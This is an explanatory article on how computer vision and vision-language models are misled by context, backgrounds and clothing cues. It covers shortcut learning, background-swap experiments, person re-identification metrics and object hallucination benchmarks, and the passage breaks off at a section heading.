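# Failures of object and individual recognition in AI systems: how context and clothing mislead them

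## How a vision system decides what or whom it sees

Computer vision systems take in images or video and report what they show. Some identify kinds of things, such as cups or dogs, while others identify a particular person, animal or object. Both rely on cues. A cue is any feature of the input that the system uses to reach its answer, such as the curve of a handle, the colour of a coat, the wall behind a person, or the faint traces a particular camera leaves in its pictures. Many cues merely accompany the thing being identified. A system may recognise cows by the grass around them, or people by their jackets. It will seem accurate until it is shown a cow on a beach or a person who has changed clothes.

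Category recognition means deciding what kind of thing an image shows, such as a mug, while individual recognition means deciding which particular mug it is. A good system ignores a chipped rim or blue glaze when deciding whether something is a mug, but such details are almost the only way to tell one mug from another. The handle doesn't help identify a particular mug, because every mug has one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IIR-VLM*, call individual recognition "instance-level recognition" and give person re-identification as its most prominent example. Person re-identification means finding images of the same person taken by other cameras or at other times, usually from the whole body.

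### From an image to a label

A classifier handles the category question. It is a neural network, that is, a layered calculation whose many constants (its weights) training has adjusted. Most of the layers serve to turn the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that stands for the image. The last layer holds one row of weights for each class. Multiplying the embedding $h$ entry by entry with the row $u_i$ and adding up the products, plus a constant $b_i$, gives the score for class $i$, and a further step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

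$$s_i = u_i \cdot h + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far*, treat each row of weights as a prototype of its class, so an image gets, roughly, the label of the prototype it lines up with best. They compared the rows in ten classifiers and found that related classes lay close together, with hens near other birds and holsters near weapons.

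A classifier can only assign classes from a fixed list. One trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, divides its probabilities among 1,000 classes whatever the photograph shows. Those classes don't include a specific object such as "my mug". An engineer could add it and retrain the classifier, but would have to do so for every new mug. This would be impractical for identifying people in a camera network, where new people appear all day.

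### From an image to a match

A matcher therefore does without the list. It turns the image to be identified (the query) into an embedding, does the same for a set of stored images (the gallery), and measures how alike the embeddings are. The common measure is cosine similarity, which *A Convolutional Baseline for Person Re-Identification Using Vision and Language Descriptions* (2020) applies to query and gallery in this form:

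$$\text{sim}(q, g) = \frac{q \cdot g}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two embeddings by the product of their vector lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

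The result then depends on what information the embedding has kept. Shi and colleagues tested this with photographs of household products. Each test compared one query image with a gallery of five similar-looking items, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, the most similar gallery image was the right one in 58.5% of cases. The researchers then trained the same network further to tell individual objects apart, partly with a rule that pulls embeddings of the same object together and pushes those of different objects apart. Accuracy rose to 91.4%. The method of comparison had not changed, so the improvement came from the embedding.

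Once it has the similarities, a matcher can rank the gallery or apply a threshold. Suppose a photograph of my mug is the query and the gallery holds five images:

| Gallery image | Similarity to the query | Same mug? |
|---|---|---|
| My mug on the desk | 0.91 | Yes |
| A colleague's mug, same colour | 0.78 | No |
| My mug in the dishwasher | 0.66 | Yes |
| A white mug | 0.40 | No |
| A drinking glass | 0.22 | No |

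With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the top two images. It makes one false match, treating two individuals as one (the colleague's mug), and one missed match, treating one individual as two (my mug in the dishwasher). Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes only the false match, and lowering it to 0.6 fixes only the missed one. No threshold gets all five images right, because the colleague's mug scored higher than my mug in the dishwasher.

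Researchers usually score the ranking instead. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked gallery image shows the right individual, and this query counts as a success. It is a lenient measure, since one easy match is enough. Mean average precision (mAP) takes account of all the correct images. At each position that holds one, the evaluator works out what fraction of the images so far are correct: here 1 out of 1 at the first position and 2 out of 3 at the third. The average of the two, 0.83, is the query's average precision. If a second query puts its two correct images second and third, its fractions are 1/2 and 2/3 and its average precision is 0.58. Over both queries the mAP is 71% and the rank-1 accuracy 50%. *CHIRLA* (2025), a dataset for person re-identification, pairs the two measures for this reason, and *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification*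 (2025) lists them as the field's most common. (The review computes average precision from a smoothed curve, which can shift the figure a little.)

Both measures depend on which images are in the gallery. A person seen on camera 3 is easiest to match to another frame of them from camera 3, because the lighting and background are the same. Evaluators commonly leave such images out. The protocol in *Improving Person Re-Identification with Temporal Constraints* (2021), which is similar to that of the older Market-1501 benchmark, excludes every gallery image that shows the same person as the query and comes from the same camera.

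A system that ranks a gallery always puts something first, even when the right individual is missing. If my mug is not in the gallery, my colleague's comes first. Rank-1 accuracy normally assumes a "closed set", in which every query has a counterpart in the gallery. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) also describes an "open set", in which the system needs a threshold to decide when a query is somebody new. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a test of face search by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a system that returns a fixed number of candidates has a false positive rate of 100%, because a search for a person who is not in the database still produces names.

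A stricter threshold also makes a system miss more of the people who are in its gallery. In a supplement to that test, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) searched a gallery of 12 million people with good portrait photographs. The best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. But when the threshold was so strict that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery returned anybody, the best algorithms missed 3 to 5% of the people who were in it. In thousands of cases, the right photograph ranked first but still fell below the kind of threshold a working system would need. An accuracy figure for a matcher therefore means little without the threshold and gallery used to measure it. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. For unlocking a phone, NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests that one false match in 10,000 attempts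 and one missed match in 100,000 would be a good balance. An airport or a prison, which makes far more comparisons a day, would need a different setting.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In the usual design, as described by Shi and colleagues, an image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a small connecting network (the projector) converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece, based on the image and all the text so far. Such a model needs no fixed list of classes. A user can show it a photograph and ask whether there is a mug in it, or show it six and ask which of the last five contains the mug from the first. On the second kind of task, with look-alike galleries of objects, people, faces and pets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since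 superseded, averaged 79.4%, well above the 20% expected from random guessing but well below what specialised training achieves. Gallery size is another limit. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) consider it infeasible for a vision-language model to check a large gallery image by image, so they had two conventional matchers shortlist at most 16 candidates and used the vision-language model to reorder them. This raised average rank-1 accuracy from 51.4% for the better matcher to 64.4%.

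### Why training rewards the wrong cue

Training determines which cues a network uses. At each step, the procedure shows the network a labelled image, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Any feature that helps reduce the error gains influence, whether or not it belongs to the labelled object. If every training photograph of my mug also shows my desk, the grain of the wood reduces the error just as well as the chip in the mug's rim.

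Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the term "shortcut learning" its current use. They applied it to a group of problems that researchers had known by other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it guessed at random when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the position.

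At least three rules fit those training pictures equally well: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A person assumes that shape is what matters, but nothing in the data favours it. The network's design can favour it, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned to sort by position.

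Here, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what makes that answer right. The field has not agreed on a more exact definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contrasts two. In the performance-based definition, a shortcut is a feature that yields high accuracy on data like the training data. In the causal definition, it is a feature whose link to the label is not causal and so becomes unreliable when the process behind the data changes. Under all of these definitions, whether a cue is a shortcut depends as much on the task as on the cue. A red jacket is a good way to find a child who went missing in a shop ten minutes ago, but it is a shortcut for recognising the same child next week, when the child may be wearing something else.

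Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a network often does not settle on the more reliable of two cues. They separated a cue's predictivity (how often it points to the right label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input) and built artificial data in which they could vary each separately. In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each was a cue to the label. When both cues were 90% reliable, a standard image network relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle's availability was set at four times the square's, the network over-relied on the circle even when its colour was the less reliable cue.

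Linear models showed little of this bias. It appeared with a single layer of nonlinear units and grew as the researchers added layers, which suggests that it comes from deep networks themselves and not only from careless datasets. Hermann and colleagues propose that it may be one reason why backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does, have so much influence. According to the literature that *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) surveys, networks also rely on simple accompanying features even when more informative ones are present but harder to learn.

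### Changing one cue at a time

An ordinary accuracy score will not expose a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same accompanying cues. Researchers can test for a shortcut by changing one cue, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the system's answer changes.

The experimenter can swap the cue or remove it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions in language, uses a swap. In training, task A always appears with visual cue A and task B with cue B. In the test, task A appears with cue B and task B with cue A. For the mugs, this means putting mine on the colleague's desk and the colleague's on mine. A system that goes by the mug identifies both correctly, while one that goes by the desk mistakes each for the other. The study also measures a "shortcut rate", the share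 of all test runs in which the robot attempts the task associated with the visual cue. This is useful because a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the robot followed the wrong cue or was merely confused.

If editing a cue such as the background changes a system's answer, and the edit altered nothing else, the cue affected that system's answers on those images. Altering only the cue is hard, because pasting an object onto a new background also changes its size and position and leaves an edge around it, any of which might affect the classifier's answer. Few experiments check whether these side effects explain their results. Bersch and colleagues, who built their test images this way, did, and their main result held after they allowed for placement, scale and visible edges.

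Swapping a cue and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about how much a system relies on it. In 2019 a group led by Robert Geirhos made images that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture and people by the shape, and many researchers concluded that such networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network forced to choose between conflicting cues may follow one only because it is more conspicuous. In the 2019 images, the texture covered the background as well as the object.

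Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of forcing networks to choose between them. When they smoothed away much of the texture in the images, a standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they destroyed local shape by cutting each image into a grid of 36 squares and shuffling them, the network kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Their case against the forced choice is strong, but they acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds hard block edges, which could themselves reduce accuracy.

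A system may use a cue even if removing that cue doesn't change its answer. If the chip and the glaze both identify my mug, painting over the chip may make no difference because the glaze is enough to identify it. The size of an effect in a swap test is also not an error rate for daily use, which depends on how often the individual appears without the cue or the cue appears on another individual. A matcher that relies entirely on clothing may do very well on footage from a single afternoon, when most people keep the same clothes on.

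## How the background affects object recognition

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service's highest-confidence tag was "cow". For cows by the sea, its five highest-confidence tags included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

### Animals at unfamiliar sites

A few photographs prove little, since the seaside cows may also have been smaller or harder to see. Beery and colleagues therefore turned to camera traps, which are fixed in one place in the wild and take pictures when heat or movement sets them off. Pictures from one trap share nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures taken at ten of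 the sites on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten sites on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine sites not used in training.

| What the classifier received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the images to the animal more than halved the error at both familiar and new sites, but the error at new sites was still more than double that at familiar ones. More training images from the same sites hardly helped. The classifier got 80.6% of the crops from new sites right with a quarter of the training images, and 83.4% with all of them. The mix of species was similar at familiar and new sites, so it probably does not explain the gap. The crops still include some background, because a box around an animal takes in some of the ground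 behind it. But the camera angle and light also change at a new site, and sometimes the type of camera does too, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes.

Moving to new sites affected the detection of animals much less than the naming of species. When the detector could use several frames from the same trigger, its error was only about 5% higher at new sites than at familiar ones. Many current systems therefore use a detector to find the animal and a classifier to name the species in the cropped image. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a large comparison in which classifying crops instead of whole images improved the F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications, by around 25%. Fergus also tested three related crop classifiers on 1,850 images of British wildlife from contributors whose pictures were not in the training archive.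 Each classifier got about 90% right when the labels were fairly coarse.

An average like that can hide large differences between sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images and text, on cropped images from 546 camera traps. The model received the list of species to expect at each trap but no training on the site itself. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

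Training the model further on a site's own pictures can raise or lower its accuracy there, depending on the method. At 20 of the traps, plain retraining on everything collected so far cut average accuracy on the next period's pictures from 75.8% to 53.2%. A method that adjusts fewer weights and compensates for rare species raised it to 82.2% instead. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the scarcity of some species in the training pictures and partly to changes at the site, where plants grow, snow falls and different animals arrive even though the camera is fixed. Their results don't show how much of the error comes from the background alone.

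### Separating the object from its background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. To isolate the effect of the background, they first trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks classified 40 to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They got a little information from the size of the hole, which reflected the size of the object, but most came from the scenery.

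Networks can learn from backgrounds, but ordinarily trained networks may not use them. To test whether they do, Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture. In one set, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a bird was pasted onto the background of another bird picture. In the other set, the background came from a class chosen at random. Both sets had the same rough edges and other traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the class information in the background.

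ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 82.3% of the first set and 76.3% of the second correctly, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and about 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training data explained this difference, and found that neither accounted for much of it.

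The same ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Moving an object to another background from its own class therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, more than twice the further drop from using a random background. Anyone who had compared only the original and mismatched pictures would have attributed the whole 20-point drop to the mismatch.

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for such backgrounds, so this figure describes the worst case, not the error rate for random pairings. They also estimate that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They counted images that a network classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background, so the estimate includes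 some errors caused by the pasting itself.

Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary ones. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) have since automated the procedure in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. A second network learns from a few hundred labelled pictures to separate objects from backgrounds, and software then fills the holes left in the backgrounds and recombines the parts. In their tests, this method beat earlier ones across a range of tasks. It also works when every training picture follows the same pattern, such as cows always standing on grass, because it creates the missing combinations.

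### From a matching background to a distant one

How well an object fits its background is a matter of degree. A hen looks less out of place when it replaces a duck in an image than when it replaces a television. Bersch and colleagues built a set of test images, ImageNet-OOC1k, to measure how intermediate degrees of mismatch affect object recognition.

They started from ImageNet photographs with hand-checked outlines of the objects. They erased the object from 1,137 pictures with image-filling software, leaving only the background, and inspected every result. Of these backgrounds, 558 show nature, 533 show places such as roads, tables and rooms, and 46 fit neither group. They also used the outlines to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds at random positions, with sizes drawn from a fixed range, to make 953,862 pictures.

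The distance between an object and a background comes from the classifier weights described earlier, in which each class has its own row. Let $i$ be the class of the pasted object and $j$ the class of the object that originally stood in the scene. In classifier $m$, the distance between them is one minus the cosine similarity of their rows:

$$D_{ij}^{(m)} = 1 - \text{sim}\left(u_i^{(m)}, u_j^{(m)}\right), \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} \tilde{D}_{ij}^{(m)}$$

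The tilde means that Bersch and colleagues first put the distances from each of the ten classifiers on a common scale so that none dominates the average. They then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 and, for each background, ranked the object classes from nearest to farthest. The measure takes no account of what the scene shows, so a beach counts as a dog's background if the erased object was a dog.

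The study tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, Vision Transformers (a newer design, explained below) and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Six representative models, shown only the empty scenes, named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, roughly nine times as many as chance would produce.

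Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower when the object was shown alone on a black, white or noisy background than when it appeared in the original photograph. The object therefore provides most of the evidence, and the context adds to it. Some of the drop may instead occur because a cut-out object on a black background is an unusual image.

When an image contained both an object and a conflicting background, the models' accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. All 35 models, including CLIP, lost accuracy between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, by 9 to 19 points and by 14.5 on average. Part of the average fall came from some cut-outs and backgrounds being harder than others. After adjusting for this, and for position and size, Bersch and colleagues still found a fall of 9.9 points.

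The experiment could be circular, because it uses classifiers to define the distance that then predicts classifiers' mistakes, and eight of the ten classifiers behind the measure were also among the 35 tested. But models from families that contributed nothing to the measure also declined, by 13.3 points on average. When the researchers built a new distance from three networks first trained on images without labels, the average decline was 12.0 points.

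When Bersch and colleagues ranked the same images by three other measures of distance, accuracy first fell and then rose again. These measures were the similarity of the class names in CLIP's text embeddings, the number of steps between the classes in the word database WordNet, and a direct comparison of example photographs. The steady decline therefore holds specifically when distance means how far apart image classifiers place two classes. Nobody has yet checked whether people would rank the pairings in the same order.

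### What happens inside a Vision Transformer

A background could cause a mistake by preventing the network from detecting the object, or the network might detect the object and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues examined this in ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer. A Vision Transformer cuts the picture into square patches, 196 in this case, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens exchange information in each layer. An additional token, the CLS token, gathers information from the whole picture, and the classifier uses only this token to classify the picture.

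Bersch and colleagues also applied the final classification step to each patch token, as if it were the CLS token, to see which class it would give. On 75,000 of the pasted pictures, the network's actual answer was right 57.2% of the time. In another 14.1%, which they call "found-but-lost", the answer was wrong even though at least 20 patches gave exactly the right class. In the remaining cases, about 29%, the answer was wrong and fewer than 20 patches gave the right class.

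In the found-but-lost cases, the network typically ranked the right class second, and in 98.7% of them the right class was among the top five. Up to the second-to-last layer, the patches and the CLS token moved together towards the right class. In the last layer, the patches continued towards it, but the CLS token moved away. The token's closeness to the right class, on a scale derived from the distance measure, dropped from about 48% to 23%.

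Most of these patches probably don't lie on the object. In the clearest successes, about 142 of the 196 patches gave the right class by the end, although the pasted objects covered only about a tenth of the picture on average. So information about the object must have spread into patches that show background.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the same kind of spreading on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The patch whose token most resembled the CLS token lay inside the box around the object in 42.7% of pictures for a Vision Transformer, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Blanking out more than half of the picture, starting with the patches most similar to the CLS token, did not reduce accuracy, but blanking out the least similar patches first made it collapse.

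Shi, Yu and Yang use the term "lazy aggregation" for a network's use of background patches as a convenient place to store information about the whole picture. The blanking test suggests that the scenery in those patches matters little to the answer, even when their tokens closely resemble the CLS token. A map of these similarities is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the background. When each patch could exchange information only with its neighbours, the patch most similar to the CLS token was on the object more often, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Shi, Yu and Yang instead changed which patches feed the CLS token during training, which improved results on 12 benchmarks.

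Most of the fall in accuracy with more distant backgrounds came from pictures in which few or no patches gave the object's class. A better way of combining the patches would therefore help little with these pictures. The share of found-but-lost cases changed only modestly as the distance grew.

For the found-but-lost cases, Bersch and colleagues tried a simple repair. It replaces the network's first choice with its second if three conditions hold:

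- the two have nearly equal scores;
- the patches supporting the second choice sit closer together than those supporting the first;
- the two classes are far apart on the distance scale, so that the rule does not swap one kind of bird for another.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost pictures and, incidentally, 428 other errors, but it made 456 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. This is an in-sample result, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures they used to measure the gain. When they applied the rule unchanged to four other Vision Transformers, it gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the smallest of the four, it made more right answers wrong than it corrected found-but-lost pictures, and the net gain was positive only because it also corrected other errors. Bersch and colleagues offer the rule for studying the errors, not for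 correcting them in working systems.

### When the background helps

Although accuracy declined on average, it rose with some backgrounds. As the pasted object became less related to the scene, accuracy fell in 184 of the 260 scenes Bersch and colleagues used but rose in the other 76, and the upward trend was strong in 25 of those. Accuracy mostly fell in natural scenes, while the scenes where it rose were more often rooms, streets and other human surroundings. The reason is unknown, but perhaps almost any object can turn up on a table, whereas fewer are likely on a coral reef.

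The background's effect also differs between models. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two vision-language models to choose the name of an object in a photograph from eight options. They then greyed out everything except the object and asked again. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL3.5's fell from 91% to 76%.

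However, the design of the question favours the use of context. The seven wrong options were objects typical of seven other kinds of scene, so a model that recognised a bathroom could often pick the right answer without identifying the object. InternVL's 15-point loss shows that it used the scene, but the scene would have helped less if the options had included several bathroom objects. Relying on the scene can also lead such models to report objects that are absent.

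Context is most useful when the object is blurred, tiny or half hidden, and people also rely on it then. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against treating every link between object and background as spurious. They point out that the usual remedy, suppressing the background in training, also discards information the classifier sometimes needs.

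### Recognising the object and the whole picture separately

Their alternative, RCOR, classifies the picture twice and then decides which answer to keep. First, a detector draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its kind, and gives each box an "objectness" score $w$. A classifier then names the contents of each box, with a confidence $p$. RCOR keeps the box $k$ with the highest product of the two scores. The classifier also names the whole picture, with confidence $p_F$. If $w_1$ is the highest objectness score of any box, the final answer is

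$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \text{the answer for box } k & \text{if } w_k p_k > w_1 p_F \\ \text{the answer for the whole picture} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the chosen box is also the most object-like one, the two $w$ terms cancel and the method chooses the more confident answer. In one example, CLIP labelled a cropped car as a plug with 46% confidence but the whole picture as a car with 80%, so the method correctly chose "car". In another, CLIP labelled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89% confidence and the crop "apple" with 99%, so the method correctly chose "apple".

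Janouskova and colleagues tested the method with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and SigLIP 2, which matches pictures with written class names. Neither model needed further training. The animal pictures in the table come from a collection that groups photographs of each species by whether the background is common or rare for it. Hard ImageNet consists of 15 classes that are strongly associated with their backgrounds.

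| Test pictures | Model | Whole picture | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | SigLIP 2 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | SigLIP 2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
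| Hard ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Hard ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |

As expected, cropping alone helped on rare backgrounds and hurt on Hard ImageNet. The combination usually beat the better of its two components and came close in every other row. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of this advantage may come simply from having two attempts at each picture.

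Test sets built from rare backgrounds may overstate how much the background matters. ConvNeXt's accuracy was 15.6 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones when tested on whole pictures, and still 11.5 points lower when tested on crops. Unless the strip of scenery left inside the box has a very strong effect, most of that gap has some other cause, such as smaller or less clearly visible animals. The improvement from cropping also depends little on finding the object. Trimming the edges off every picture, without a detector, brought ConvNeXt to 76.7% on the rare backgrounds, only a point below RCOR. The detector mattered more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. Trimming raised accuracy on that set from 10.4% to 13.8%, while RCOR raised it to 25.6%.

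The rule relies on confidence, so it fails when a network is confidently wrong. In Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, each breed has one kind of background in training and a different one in the test. A ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures got 37.9% right, and one trained and tested on crops got 94.3%. Combining the two networks gave 83.0%, so adding the background back lowered accuracy by 11 points.

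RCOR also depends on how well the detector's boxes locate the right object. EVA-02, a much larger network, scored 90.1% on ImageNet by itself but 89.3% with RCOR. When the researchers used the correct label to help the detector find the right object, which no working system could do, accuracy rose to 90.3%.

Fungi grow in particular habitats, and cropping a large set of fungus photographs to the mushroom lowered ConvNeXt's score by 2.6 points. Context can also come from outside the image. In a separate test on the same collection, Janouskova and colleagues adjusted the classifier's probabilities using written records of where each specimen grew and the known frequency of each species in each habitat. This raised accuracy on the cropped photographs, averaged across species, from 44.0% to 48.2%.

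## How vision-language models report what a scene leads them to expect

Users can ask a vision-language model about objects that aren't in the picture as well as those that are, so a scene can mislead the model in two ways. The model may report an absent object that the scene suggests, or it may miss or misname one that is there but doesn't fit. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from OpenAI's GPT-5. For a baseball field with no ball in view, the model correctly answered that there was no car but reported a sports ball. In a picture of an office, it found the mouse but missed a prominent train. A model can also report an absent object by misnaming one that is there. In an example from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. This kind of mistake matters more in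 the school gun alerts discussed later.

Relying on the scene is not a fault in itself. If the visible detail depends only on whether the object is there, the two kinds of evidence combine like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{scene, detail})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{scene, detail})} = \frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{scene})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{scene})} \times \frac{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{absent})}$$

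Suppose nine in ten pictures of baseball fields contain a ball, so the odds that a given picture contains one are 9 to 1. A blurred detail that is three times as likely without a ball lowers the odds to 3 to 1, and "yes" is still the better answer. A clear view that is a hundred times as likely without a ball lowers them to about 1 to 11, and the answer should be "no". Li and colleagues argue that models rely on the scene when the detail is weak, and that training encourages this by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Relying on the scene when the detail is clear would be a worse fault.

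### Objects in the wrong scene

Li and colleagues began with 50 yes-or-no questions from POPE, an older test of whether models report objects correctly. They kept each photograph and its correct answer but changed the object in the question. For a baseball field, for example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat, and for a rural scene with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck. Four models, including GPT-5, got 96 to 100% of the original questions right but only 56 to 60% of the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The scene doesn't account for all of that drop, because a model that reports a sheep where a cow is standing may have confused two similar animals.

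The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. To find objects that were present but out of place, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a photograph, asked whether a smaller one would be there, and kept the smaller objects for which it answered "no". To find absent objects that would suit the scene, they used CLIP to rank object names by how well they matched a similar photograph. A manual check of 300 questions found six faulty questions and 125 more in which the mismatch was only borderline.

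GPT-5 answered 78.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 88.6% on POPE. The table, from a separate comparison, shows how much accuracy depended on whether the researchers chose objects at random or by the methods above.

| Model | Present, random | Present, unexpected | Absent, random | Absent, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 71.9% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% | 74.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% |
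| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% | 68.8% | 97.8% | 81.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.5% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 53.1% |

Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for named objects, found most of the unexpected objects but also reported almost half of the expected ones that were absent. The three vision-language models probably did worse on present objects partly because of size, since the unexpected objects all came from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. Size does not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects in POPE and 84.3% in the new benchmark.

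A more direct comparison uses the same picture before and after editing. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 97.1% of questions about whether something was present in the original pictures. After the pictures were edited to contradict what is usually true, it got 57.7% right, and another 36.5% of its answers matched what is usually true instead of what the picture showed.

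*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 124 generated scenes, each with an odd object present and an expected one edited out. GPT-5.2 scored 85.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 85.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 88.5%. These scores don't measure the influence of the scene alone, because six in ten questions came with a misleading sentence such as "I am certain there is no object in the image".

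### When a fitting scene helps

In *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?* (2025), Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh compared people with models on simulated indoor scenes. They placed objects in an intact room or in a phase-scrambled one, which has no recognisable layout but keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine detail. People recognised objects better in intact rooms, especially when the objects were partly hidden, crowded or at an unusual angle.

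Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers trained without language did not show this advantage. Models trained with language, such as CLIP, came close to human accuracy, and they used context most like people did when choosing between written descriptions. A simulated room is a less specific clue than the background of an ImageNet photograph, which may identify a single class. This difference may explain why the networks trained without language lacked the advantage here, even though Bersch and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did worse when objects were removed from their original photographs.

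*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) tested how vision-language models name objects in altered photographs. The scene helped the models name objects that fit it, but distracted them when an object didn't belong.

### What a model infers from a single object

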